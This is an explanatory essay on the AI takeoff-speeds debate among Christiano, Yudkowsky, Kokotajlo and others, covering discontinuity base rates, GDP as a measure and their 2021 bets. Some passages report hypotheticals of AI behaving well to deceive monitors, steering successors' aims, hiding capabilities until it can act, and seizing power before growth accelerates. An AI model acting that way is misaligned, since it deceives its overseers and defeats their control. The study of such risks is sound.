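AI Impacts described the study's 32% as a loose upper bound on the share of all technologies that jump, because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps. The figure may be too low in one respect, since they examined some trends for only part of their history. The data were often poor. For example, two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but perhaps only because nobody recorded the machines before them. Grace expected many small errors, though she would have been surprised if corrections had added or removed more than three of the ten main events.

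Even so, the work led her to conclude that discontinuities, particularly large ones, were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. The group then received better suggestions and came across many jumps where it had not been looking for any. Using a more systematic method, it also found cases that nobody would notice on a graph, but she was less sure how much those mattered.

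Grace gave two rates for large, robust jumps. Such jumps occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, which suggests about a 3% chance of one over thirty years, but that average includes long periods when hardly anything changed. Measured by progress instead of time, the chance that a technology reached any given level in such a jump was about 14%. The second figure suits AGI better, because AGI is a level of ability and AI was progressing quickly. It is still only an upper bound, for the same reason as the 32%.

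In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were not looking for jumps. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24%, had a big jump. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, about 8% of technologies would have a large, robust jump at some point, which Sempere rounded to 10%.

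This sample is fairer, but the judgments are less rigorous. AI Impacts had studied eight of the technologies in detail, and Sempere had rated seven of those as plausibly showing a big jump. A commenter familiar with the AI Impacts study reported that it had found discontinuities in only three of the eight, though all three were large and robust. The commenter also noted that broad categories such as robotics contain many separate technologies, so most categories might include a jump even if jumps are rare.

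Sempere then raised the estimate for AI from 10% to about 30%, relying on forecasting experience rather than a formal method, partly because GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while the largest earlier language model, released a few months before, had 17 billion. Several commenters disagreed, arguing that OpenAI had noticed that language models improve predictably with size and had paid for a bigger one, and that GPT-3's accuracy at predicting text seemed to follow the existing trend. One commenter pointed out that a model can be on trend in predicting text and still jump in a skill such as writing code, but did not think GPT-3 had done so in any strategically important skill.

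### Applying the base rate to AGI

These results suggest that a large jump on the way to AGI is unlikely but would be well within the normal range for past technologies. The rate of large jumps should probably be lower for AI if many people are competing to improve exactly the abilities that matter, as they were by 2020. It should be higher if AGI has to pass a threshold, like the width of the Atlantic, before its other strengths are useful.

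Another commenter on Sempere's post thought the exercise almost useless for judging risk. The commenter argued that anyone who searches enough archives can find some measure on which an invention looks continuous, but that few people at the time will have been watching that measure. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond, and wondered how continuous progress in large ships had seemed to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that this did not apply to the survey, which had counted radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it through several versions during the Second World War. The objection still matters for Christiano's hope that a gradual takeoff would give people warning, since warning depends on what they notice and how fast they can act.

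Another difficulty is that the study measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which makes them easy to find in slow trends and very hard to find in fast ones. Explosives had improved so little over a thousand years that almost any real advance would have counted as centuries of progress. A technology that doubles in power every 18 months improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so even a fiftyfold improvement overnight would fall short of the ten years of progress needed to count as a jump.

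AI was a fast trend of this kind. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American project that had spent about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computing power was then growing, that ten-thousandfold leap would have equaled slightly less than four years of progress. AI Impacts would not have counted it even as a moderate discontinuity, but it would have been enough to skip almost all of the four-year interval in which Christiano expected the world economy to double.

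## First responses and the separation of speed, continuity and power, 2018–2020

Christiano's readers began to distinguish smoothness from speed in their first discussion of his essay. He had posted a short version on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, partly hoping that someone would offer a case for fast takeoff that made sense to him.

### Reactions on LessWrong

Several readers moved towards Christiano's view. One said that the passage on chimpanzees had persuaded them most. This reader had assumed that people who expected a slow takeoff underestimated what AI could become, but now saw that a slow takeoff meant more change, sooner. Another reader summarised the argument as saying that developers must trade qualities such as generality and speed against each other, and that sudden leaps are unlikely because the best available combinations improve gradually. Christiano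 accepted this summary as accurate.

One reader who already knew Christiano's opinion moved away from it after reading the essay, because they had expected such a careful argument to be more convincing. Christiano answered that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments. If they have judged correctly how strong the arguments are likely to be, they will be disappointed about as often as they are impressed.

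LessWrong user Raemon redrew the graph of the two takeoff paths, and one reader later valued the drawing more than Christiano's post. Raemon had vaguely associated slow takeoff with the idea that existing institutions would cope. Another reader complained that the graph's vertical axis had no unit and its horizontal axis had no dates, which made the whole disagreement seem vapid. The complaint was fair, because the graph shows that AI has larger early effects on the slow path but not how large they are or how long they last.

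The word "slow" drew objections too. One reader said it suggested science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades. They would have called a takeoff of a few years fast, since it leaves institutions little time to prepare, and proposed "moderate" as a compromise. When someone else suggested stating whether a takeoff would take years or decades, Christiano asked what they would call an economy that doubled in 16 years, then 8, then 4, then 2. The length of that takeoff depends on when one starts counting, since the whole sequence takes 30 years but the last two doublings take only six.

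### What MIRI thought the disagreement was about

Bensinger thought MIRI and Christiano disagreed less about whether takeoff would take months or years than about whether people would first build a "proto-AGI" nearly as good as AGI at everything strategically important. He often described MIRI's view as being that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of its development, which is not obviously faster than the takeoff Christiano expected. He thought MIRI's disagreement with Hanson was more about whether anyone would invent AGI at a particular time and place at all.

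Christiano expected only months between AI that was better than people at everything and a "singularity", so he and MIRI largely agreed that the end of a takeoff would be quick. He thought this interval mattered little for safety, because if people had failed to make AI pursue the aims they intended, they would be dead before those months began.

In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Bensinger passed on short responses from his colleagues. Soares said people usually used "discontinuity" for misreadings of his position. He expected different teams to build AI in different ways, and some of the resulting systems to improve extremely steeply when they first began to work, so that one might surpass all of human knowledge in an afternoon. His example was AlphaZero. It had no massive jumps in its own learning, but its redesigned architecture learned much faster than the version of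 AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one, not a jump during a single system's training. The system Soares described would therefore count as a discontinuity in her sense if earlier systems were far behind it.

In April 2019, fourteen months after the two essays appeared, a LessWrong user asked whether anybody had published a proper rebuttal. Bensinger answered that MIRI had not had time, and that nobody should take its silence for agreement. Some of his colleagues suspected that enough computing hardware for AGI might already exist, and they thought it more likely than Christiano did that AGI would depend on new insights. He compared the two sides to people in the early twentieth century arguing about a nuclear bomb before they understood the physics, with one side imagining a better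 kind of TNT and the other a small Sun. He meant the comparison only to illustrate how far apart their expectations were, not as evidence about AI.

### Smoothness, speed and warning

Søren Elverlin, who had presented Christiano's essay to the AISafety.com Reading Group, also answered the 2019 question. The group thought the essay's definition of fast takeoff combined three things: how long takeoff lasts, how smooth progress is around the human level, and whether takeoff happens in one place.

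A reader of Christiano's post had already invented two people, Alice and Bob, to show that such answers can vary independently. Alice expects AI to speed up the whole economy and to favour large, centralised projects, but thinks people will control their AI systems fairly easily. Her scenario leaves little calendar time to solve safety problems, but plenty of time measured in economic doublings. Bob expects fairly ordinary growth for many decades, until one system crosses a threshold and spirals out of control, which leaves plenty of time before takeoff but almost none once it starts.

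Lukas Gloor, also answering the 2019 question, argued that a takeoff could be hard even without a break in the capability curve. If developers release a new leading system every two months and capability is rising steeply enough, each system will be far ahead of the last, and a project two months ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Gloor was unsure how steep the curve would be, but the argument shows that continuity alone does not limit how much can change between one system and the next.

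Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the company Mechanize, thought confusing terminology might be causing much of the debate. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, he defined a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress, and no single project suddenly jumps ahead. This definition doesn't mention economic growth or set a minimum duration.

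In 2020, Sammy Martin applied the same distinction to a complaint by the philosopher William MacAskill, who had said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the newer arguments for AI risk had little in common with Bostrom's. Martin replied that the two sides still agreed about a great deal. Both would expect a slightly superhuman AI to improve itself very quickly if it were placed in a world with no other AI. They disagreed about what would happen before such an AI existed. Martin argued that takeoff would be discontinuous only if self-improvement went from impossible to possible all at once, and that the old argument for an intelligence explosion did not establish that it would.

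Martin used guns to explain why progress usually looks smooth even when individual inventions either work or fail. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus did more damage and was easier to use, but fired more slowly and was much less accurate. Many separate inventions then turned it into the musket and the rifle, and no single one produced most of the improvement. On this account, a technology improves suddenly when it needs several breakthroughs before it works at all, or when so few people are working on it that one team can make several in quick succession. Martin thought the second reason was unlikely to apply to AI because of its commercial value, so the remaining debate was about whether AI needs several breakthroughs before it works at all.

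Another 2020 post distinguished between breaks in the trend, the steepness of progress and its length in calendar time, and asked how each would affect people's ability to respond. A sudden jump might alarm everyone, though perhaps too late. Rapid but continuous change might also alarm people, because the upheaval would be visible. If progress were continuous and gentle for many years, people would have more time to act, but they might get used to each change and miss the danger.

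*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considered a slow takeoff more likely to end well, but described a similar danger. People had a definite moment to stop and check for a catastrophe before the first nuclear test and before particle-collider experiments. If AI improves in small steps, researchers may take each one without examining the risk carefully. A fast takeoff would provide such a moment only if somebody recognised the dangerous step beforehand, and people who expect a hidden threshold have little reason to count on that.

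Readers of *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* also discussed whether older AIs could keep newer ones in check. In a continuous takeoff, a new AI is only slightly better than those monitoring it, so it probably could not defeat them all. One commenter pointed out that it would then have no reason to rebel. It could behave well and subtly influence the design of its successors until most AIs had aims their developers did not intend. Nobody could then rely on those AIs as monitors. The commenter still expected more warning from a continuous takeoff, because some of the weaker systems would presumably misbehave too early.

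In the original LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that a slow takeoff might be harder to survive. After a sudden takeoff, a safe AI would only have to prevent people from building a dangerous one. After a slow takeoff, it might have to compete with dangerous superintelligences already in use, while staying safe itself. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier, and preferred plans that worked in several scenarios.

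### Whether a gradual takeoff can leave one actor in control

Christiano's critics and supporters often assumed that one actor would dominate only if AI made a sudden jump. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, offered a guess at Christiano's reasoning: when the leader reaches the level at which takeoff begins, its closest rivals have AI that is almost as good, so they can defend themselves fairly well until they catch up.

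Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used a historical analogy to question this assumption. He imagined a takeoff resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, with continuous growth across many projects. At those speeds, 30 years of industrial progress would take between about four months and three years. He thought a 30-year technological lead had been enough for a state to dominate others in the past, so a lead of a few months or years might be enough during an AI takeoff.

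Rivals usually catch up by buying, copying or stealing what the leader knows. Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could stay ahead partly by hoarding its innovations, provided that leaks did not speed up as much as innovation did. A simplified calculation shows how this works, assuming that everyone except the leader shares their discoveries at once:

leader's advantage = speed of innovation × delay before leaks × leader's share of innovation

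If the leader makes every important discovery and each takes three years to leak, the leader is three years ahead. If innovation then becomes ten times faster but leaks do not, the lead grows to 30 years of progress at the old speed. If leaks also become ten times faster, the lead stays at three years of progress at the old speed, so the argument no longer works.

One critic thought computing power, energy and data mattered more than clever people exchanging ideas, and suggested that trade between projects would change the result. Kokotajlo replied that if computing power mattered most, one project might have more of it than the others and pull ahead for as long as its money lasted. He added that a leader could buy other projects' technology without sharing its own.

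The last term of the calculation creates a bigger problem. If the leader is one of a hundred equal projects, its share of innovation is 1%, and even with innovation ten times faster and a three-year delay, its advantage is only about four months of progress at the old speed. After comments from Christiano and others, Kokotajlo planned to publish an improved version within two weeks but, while working on his response, found a serious mistake in the original. He later recommended leaving the post out of LessWrong's review of the best writing of 2019. He still believed that a gradual takeoff could give one actor a decisive advantage, but he now thought his core argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely a takeoff is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to gain that advantage.

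Control depends heavily on how concentrated AI development is, which can't be inferred from how smooth progress is. A jump in technology also may not bring immediate control. One LessWrong reader noted that the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons when the Korean War began in 1950, which might not have been enough to destroy China's dispersed army of 3 million. In the reader's view, nuclear weapons did not completely change the balance of power until the late 1950s, when hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles made annihilation a credible threat.

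| Expected takeoff | Does one actor get far ahead? | Who held this view |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, within hours or at most a few years | Yes, the first project to succeed | Yudkowsky |
| Fast or moderate, with sharp acceleration around human level | Probably, if its lead is long compared with the takeoff | Bostrom |
| Continuous, over a few years | Probably not, because rivals have AI that is nearly as good | Christiano |
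| Continuous, 10–100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution | Possibly, if the leader hoards its innovations | Kokotajlo in 2019, before he found the mistake |
| Very fast growth across the whole economy | Probably not, because others can copy and trade | Hanson |

### The dispute over the name

Raemon returned to the terminology in 2024 with *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon had originally thought a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time. But if developers use AI throughout to build better AI, they could well reach superintelligence sooner than if they used it only near the end. Raemon thought clearer terms would be either "smooth" and "sharp", which were suggested in 2018, or "soft" and "hard", which perhaps had more history. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" were accurate but had too many syllables to catch on. Raemon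 had tried to write the same post three years earlier but got stuck choosing between the first two pairs.

This time Raemon published without settling on a pair of terms and added a poll. A commenter noted that "smooth or gradual" versus "sharp or abrupt" was leading, but objected that people had begun to associate these words with steady improvements in chatbots. If laboratories improved their AI faster than anyone could put it to use, steady progress in the laboratory could still lead to a takeoff that Christiano would call fast.

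Another objection was that "smooth" doesn't specify how long the takeoff lasts. One commenter imagined that superintelligence takes 10³⁴ computing operations to train and the first AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10³³. Developers who steadily increased their spending could get from one to the other in about a year, even if both were decades away. Another commenter noted that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. They preferred to name a start and end point and estimate the time between them, for example from when senior officials recognize what is coming to when AIs could take over the world. This is clearer than any of the paired labels, though it takes longer to say.

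*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, by Alexander, noted that Davidson had also disliked the terms. A later comment on Raemon's post showed how hard the terms were to replace. The commenter had understood "fast" to mean a steep curve, not an early date, so they found Raemon's title confusing too. They suggested "slow doubling before faster doubling", which is close to Christiano's original definition.

"Continuous" became a common alternative to "slow", but people discussing the scenario *AI 2027* after its publication in 2025 still sorted takeoffs into those Christiano would call slow and those he would call fast. Some writers kept "slow" in quotation marks and explained that a slow takeoff could still make the world unrecognisable within a few years.

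## Whether economic output is the right measure, 2020–2021

Christiano defined slow takeoff by world output because he thought output would be a good guide to AI's other effects, including its military ones. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that output is a poor guide to what safety researchers care about most, which he called the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come well before any disaster, for example when a company finishes training a dangerous system, and would probably be a stretch of time rather than a single day.

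Kokotajlo was responding to people who treated economic growth as an early warning. Some had told him that AI able to transform the economy must be more than five years away, because otherwise weaker AI would already be raising growth. Others said that anyone who thought such AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should think it nearly as likely that growth would reach 8% a year by 2025. If the point of no return can come before growth speeds up, people who relied on either argument could feel reassured until it was too late.

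### How control could be lost before growth accelerates

Faster growth requires AI with certain abilities and time for businesses to put them to use. Losing control may require different abilities and a different delay. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI able to speed up growth arrives in 2030 but takes five years to spread, while AI able to seize power arrives in 2032 and needs one year. Humans would then lose control in 2033, two years before growth accelerates. Kokotajlo thought that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why both the abilities and the delays match.

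He listed several ways humans could lose control to AI before economic growth accelerated. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but a single copy could be the power behind a political faction. Conquest can also be faster than economic growth, which requires building factories, developing products and displacing established firms. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI whose safety training had failed might not even need to conquer anyone. It would only have to persuade the authorities that the training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, and many respected people would probably already be saying the same.

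Other routes depend more on what people do. A company or government that dismisses the risk could use AI to win the argument about it. AI persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that nobody can agree on safety measures. Rival superpowers could keep their best AI off the market, so that it adds little to output. Research tools could improve so fast that laboratories build something dangerous while the rest of the economy is still adopting earlier inventions. One reader added that an AI might get people to help it without paying them, in which case GDP would not record the work.

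Kokotajlo offered these as possibilities and accepted that growth might accelerate first. Having many routes helps his case, since only one has to come before that acceleration. But several require an AI that is brilliant at politics or persuasion yet of little use to most businesses. By Christiano's argument about profits, investors would have a strong reason to close that gap.

### The European conquests

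Kokotajlo's main precedent was European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. On his reading, people elsewhere had lost most of their power to change the outcome while world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend.

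A commenter replied that an observer who knew where to look could already have seen extraordinary growth by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the earlier rate was fast for its time. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times, but rough estimates put the actual increase closer to 50 times. The commenter compared this to a case where American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and observers agree only at the end of the second doubling that a new era has begun.

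Kokotajlo conceded that the colonial precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for a long gap between losing control and faster growth. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, because growth should accelerate there first. The precedent therefore supports watching the leading economies more than it supports ignoring economic data.

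In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett gave stronger evidence of delay. New general-purpose technologies usually take time to raise productivity growth, and they can even slow it at first. Businesses had to reorganise at considerable cost before they benefited from steam engines, electric dynamos and computers.

### Other measures of takeoff

Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by conditions in the period before the first major point of no return. The more of the following conditions hold, the slower the takeoff.

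| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Warning shots | Smaller AI failures happen first, and people can learn from them |
| Variety | The important AIs differ from one another and are not all copies of one model |
| Awareness of risk | Far more people are worried about AI |
| Many projects | Progress is spread widely, not concentrated in a few places |
| Upheaval | The world is already strange, with many important things happening fast |

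He admitted that this definition was imprecise, but he preferred to refine a relevant definition rather than keep a precise but irrelevant one. After a reader suggested including how foreseeable events were, he considered a general category for how surprised the important decision-makers would be. He also thought AI companies' share prices were a significantly better measure than world GDP, though not a great one.

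These conditions describe what Christiano hoped a slow takeoff would bring, so they bear more directly on whether people would be ready. However, observers could disagree about whether the conditions had been met, even after the event. Some conditions could also hold while others fail, for instance if everyone is alarmed but only two projects matter. The doubling test cannot settle such a case, but anyone with the output figures can apply it.

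### Why Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend

In September 2021 Yudkowsky gave separate reasons for doubting that weaker AI would visibly affect world output. He expected growth to continue at about its usual rate until AI killed everyone, which he thought would take seconds. GDP adds up many activities, and many of these depend on one another, so a huge improvement in one barely raises the total. He thought an AGI could avoid this limit only by building its own economy.

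His main reason was that laws and institutions already stop people from using good ideas. Slow approval, for example, would cancel out the gains from faster vaccine design. Governments that wanted to raise output could allow more housing and immigration, but they mostly chose not to, and he expected them to stop AI from building houses too. A car that drives itself in 99% of road situations is worth almost nothing on ordinary roads. It could work in a new city fenced off from other vehicles, but nobody was building such cities.

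Yudkowsky argued that this kind of economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the obstacles. The digital currency e-gold was illegal, so making it 10% better would have achieved nothing, whereas Bitcoin evaded regulators for long enough to become enormous. An AI might similarly have little effect until it could overcome or bypass human institutions, and by then it would be extremely dangerous.

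He also expected AIs to bide their time until they could hide everything, and their operators might take this good behaviour as a sign of safety. The operators might hide things too, because showing off a system that could nearly design a revolutionary factory, for example, would attract unwelcome attention without yet giving them the power to do what they wanted.

Concealment is a weaker explanation for flat output than regulation, because an AI can hide its intentions and still do profitable work. Output would stay flat only if the AI or its owners also held back abilities that customers would pay for, and a company spending heavily on AI has a strong reason to sell them. Regulation could keep output flat even if nobody held anything back, and it had already delayed many useful technologies.

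### Replies about regulation and delay

Christiano's 2018 essay briefly addressed the problem of delay, arguing that since existing AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, AI in between should take an intermediate time. Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano had read his critique and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought AI would speed up product development enough that companies could deploy a system and see the economic benefits in the months or years before a substantially better one existed.

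Yudkowsky replied that most of the delay came from slow adoption and bureaucracy, which better technology does not automatically speed up. Ajeya Cotra and Christiano answered that he was looking at the wrong industries, since nobody expected housing and healthcare to lead a period of explosive growth. Cotra pointed to manufacturing, shipping and research on hardware and software, where companies could use AI without dealing much with regulators or the public. Christiano added factories, solar panels, robots and power lines, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. He also expected self-driving cars to be in wide use by then, so the question was whether companies could improve cars already on the road.

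Fast growth in a few industries might raise total world output only modestly. Yudkowsky said that if the production of computing power made up 2.5% of world output and then quadrupled, the increase would seem to him much more like part of a runaway process than GDP growth in general. By itself, it would raise world output by only 7.5%, so somebody who watched only the total could miss this growth in the industry that matters most to AI.

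Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to name something measurable that would change abruptly before the end of the world. He argued that if an AI capable of destroying the world might appear suddenly, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky suggested AlphaFold 2 as a sudden success, but Christiano guessed that its economic value was small. Yudkowsky also said that if any AI product's revenue jumped, he would expect it to be in a lightly regulated business such as programming assistants or artificial companions, though he did not firmly predict a jump.

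Christiano saw from the exchange why he and Yudkowsky found it so hard to test their views. His only general measure of whether an advance mattered was money, and Yudkowsky expected institutions to keep even impressive AI from earning much. Christiano conceded that AI that looked very smart but added little value would count against his view, which was fair because his argument from profits predicts that such a gap will be small.

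### Slow progress and slow growth

The economist Eli Dourado made the clearest later case for flat output in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), which asked whether AI might change everything except the economy. He went through four large industries and found that technology was not the main obstacle in any of them. Land-use rules limit housing, lawsuits and permits delay energy projects, and rules and politics hold back transport. In medicine, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of the industry's own dysfunction. Dourado was sure that AI would disrupt the media, but they make up only about 2% of the world economy.

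Computers and the internet had already transformed office work without producing the productivity boom that people expected. As a teenager, Dourado watched a video clip over dial-up at about one frame per second and decided that online video would never work. Dourado was wrong about the technology, but maintained that it would have been right to predict that online video would add little to economic growth.

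A forum member who summarised the essay for others said it had made them more open to a discontinuous takeoff, because AI might not transform the economy until it could take over the world. A commenter objected that Dourado had argued only about economic effects, not about how fast AI would improve, so the reader should have moved from expecting a slow takeoff with large economic effects to expecting one without them. The commenter was right about capabilities, but by Christiano's definition a takeoff without economic effects cannot be slow.

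Another commenter doubted that regulation would last once AI offered growth of 20% or 30% a year, since some countries would adopt AI and others would follow for fear of falling behind. A comment under *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* suggested that one industry might be enough to speed up world growth. Semiconductor production could become the main source of faster growth by about 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, or by about 2030 if it grew by 100% a year.

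*Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines still depends on how many the regulator approves. Economists make a more general version of this argument about "weak links", the steps that limit a whole process. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who use a model to estimate that AI will raise output by 4% by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

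Output can also understate AI's benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that AI research might give the average person alive today several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more than AI's effect on total growth.

### A smooth rise that fails the doubling test

An invented example shows how far capabilities and output can diverge. Suppose human output stays at 100, and the amount AI could add if everyone used it right away grows 2.5-fold every year. In one world, people adopt each advance immediately. In the other, each advance takes three years to be adopted until year 5, when AI becomes able to get around the obstacles to adoption by itself.

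| Year | What AI could add | World output, immediate adoption | World output, delayed adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 106 | 100 |
| 1 | 15 | 115 | 101 |
| 2 | 38 | 138 | 102 |
| 3 | 94 | 194 | 106 |
| 4 | 234 | 334 | 115 |
| 5 | 586 | 686 | 686 |

Output first doubles within a single year in year 5 in both worlds. With immediate adoption, it has more than tripled over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. With delayed adoption, it has grown by only 15%, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI improves at the same steady rate in both.

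Christiano would object that the adoption delay should shrink gradually. If it starts at three years and falls by six months every year, output rises more evenly, but AI's actual contribution grows about fourfold a year because people are getting better AI and adopting it faster. Output rises by only about half, rather than doubling, in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so this takeoff also fails the test. A shrinking delay makes the change less abrupt, but Christiano's prediction holds only if the delay shrinks slowly enough.

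A failure of this kind would refute his forecast about growth and count heavily against his expectation that weaker AI would transform the economy first. It would not show that AI capabilities had jumped, or that general intelligence has a threshold like the one Yudkowsky proposed. People could still have had years of warning from watching AI improve in tests and demonstrations.

Even if world output doubled over four years before it doubled in one, that would not prove that people had kept control. Kokotajlo imagined a government that takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI costing $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy quickly. World output goes on to double in that order, but only after the point of no return has passed.

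## The 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano and their mathematics bet

Many of Yudkowsky's and Christiano's arguments about takeoff come from chat conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. Yudkowsky had been discussing with Richard Ngo how hard it would be to make AI safe, and Ngo asked him to respond to *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky wrote his running commentary on 14 September. Christiano joined that evening, and the two argued until after midnight. A week later Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion, and further conversations ran into November, with comments from Ngo, Shah, Shulman, Bensinger and others.

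Christiano objected in particular to Yudkowsky's comment that people who found the essay convincing were the kind of people whom AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had caught by surprise. Christiano thought that any predictions about 2015–2020 that one could draw from Yudkowsky's views had been much more wrong than right, and he offered to bet on what would happen by 2025. Yudkowsky agreed that he had been wrong, but only because events had moved even further from Hanson's expectations than he himself had predicted.

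Cotra tried to find out where Yudkowsky and Christiano differed. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had allowed for AI to go from subhuman to superhuman in anywhere from two hours to a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours, but Yudkowsky would not narrow the range. She then suggested thinking about how long an AI would need to take off without human help. A weak enough AI would never do so, but at some point the time needed becomes finite. Yudkowsky expected the first finite time to be short, while Christiano expected it to be long and then to shrink. Christiano said this was probably their main disagreement. They could not measure this time before a takeoff began, so they needed something else to bet on.

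### The search for a testable disagreement

Christiano expected AI to become more useful in small steps in almost every field. In 2021, he thought OpenAI's programming assistant Codex was an impressive demonstration but not yet useful. He guessed that it would soon earn up to $10 million a year and that its revenue would then double annually. He expected gradually improving assistants to make programming much faster long before AI could transform or destroy the world.

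He also expected heavy investment to come first. He pictured Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip manufacturers expanding so fast that they bid up the price of their materials. Speculators would push up the value of AI companies, which would use the money to put a significant fraction of world output into AI. Research spending would reach the trillions, and revenue probably would too. Google was then about 1% of the American economy, and he thought it and its peers might grow to 10–20%.

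| What Christiano expected before the end | Yudkowsky's response |
|---|---|
| Coding assistants improve steadily and their revenue doubles every year | They might stagnate for five years, or leap ahead in two |
| AI spending reaches the trillions while valuations soar | "Pretty darn prohibited" |
| World output grows by 10% in a single year | Hard to achieve, and a sign that Christiano was right |
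| The value of machine translation, perhaps $100 million a year, grows more like twofold than tenfold annually | Adoption could jump |

Yudkowsky nearly ruled out AI spending in the trillions because he expected regulation to stop AI from earning the profits that would justify it. He allowed for exceptions, such as a chatbot that talks hundreds of millions of people out of their money before governments can react. He also thought the dangerous system might come from a neglected approach even if the field had that much money. Spending on that scale would therefore count against his view of the economy but would not rule out a sudden takeoff.

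Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia could not go on charging about ten times what its chips cost to make, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost a similar bet the year before, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world.

### Why Yudkowsky offered so few predictions

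In the comments on the published transcript, Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both men would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, so their forecasts would be similar. Yudkowsky thought trends might break at any time but did not claim to know which ones would. He said he was more confident about what AI would do once it was far more capable. He found it hard to name anything in the next five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely.

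Christiano accepted that they might agree about the near future, but said that Yudkowsky could not then claim later events as evidence for his view. If Yudkowsky thought surprising events were common, he should be able to give them higher probabilities than Christiano did. For example, if Yudkowsky gave each of several possible surprises a 20% chance and Christiano gave each 5%, they could see whose figure was closer after enough of these predictions had been tested, and neither would need to know in advance which surprises would happen. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could publish his own forecasts for the next five years and take the credit if they came true, whether or not anyone bet against him.

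Yudkowsky's reluctance was not evidence against his view, because a theory about a threshold can be correct without predicting anything unusual below it. But his reluctance did undermine his use of past surprises as evidence. AlphaGo and GPT-3 can support his theory only if such events were more likely under his theory than under Christiano's.

The two eventually agreed on some signs that would favour Christiano, such as rapid economic growth. Signs that would favour Yudkowsky were harder to find, and Christiano remarked that Yudkowsky could not win a bet about growth "until doom". In a conversation on 3 November, however, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, would, if genuine, falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Two weeks earlier, he had posted a smaller piece of evidence in Christiano's favour.

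### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a broken trend. He argued that it added little new technology to earlier AI yet played far better than earlier Go programs. Christiano replied that hardly anybody had been trying to improve those programs until a large laboratory took over.

Christiano then tried to measure the jump. Go players measure differences in skill in stones, the number of extra pieces a weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. By DeepMind's figures, the first version of AlphaGo was only four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. The later versions were much further ahead. Christiano first put the best of them about five years ahead of the nearest competition,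 and then repeated the calculation using Elo ratings, the points system that chess and Go players use. The best program was about 3,200 points above the 2012 one, and earlier progress had been about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of the trend

He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware and some more because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. His final estimate was about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". AI Impacts would call a jump a moderate discontinuity once it reached ten years.

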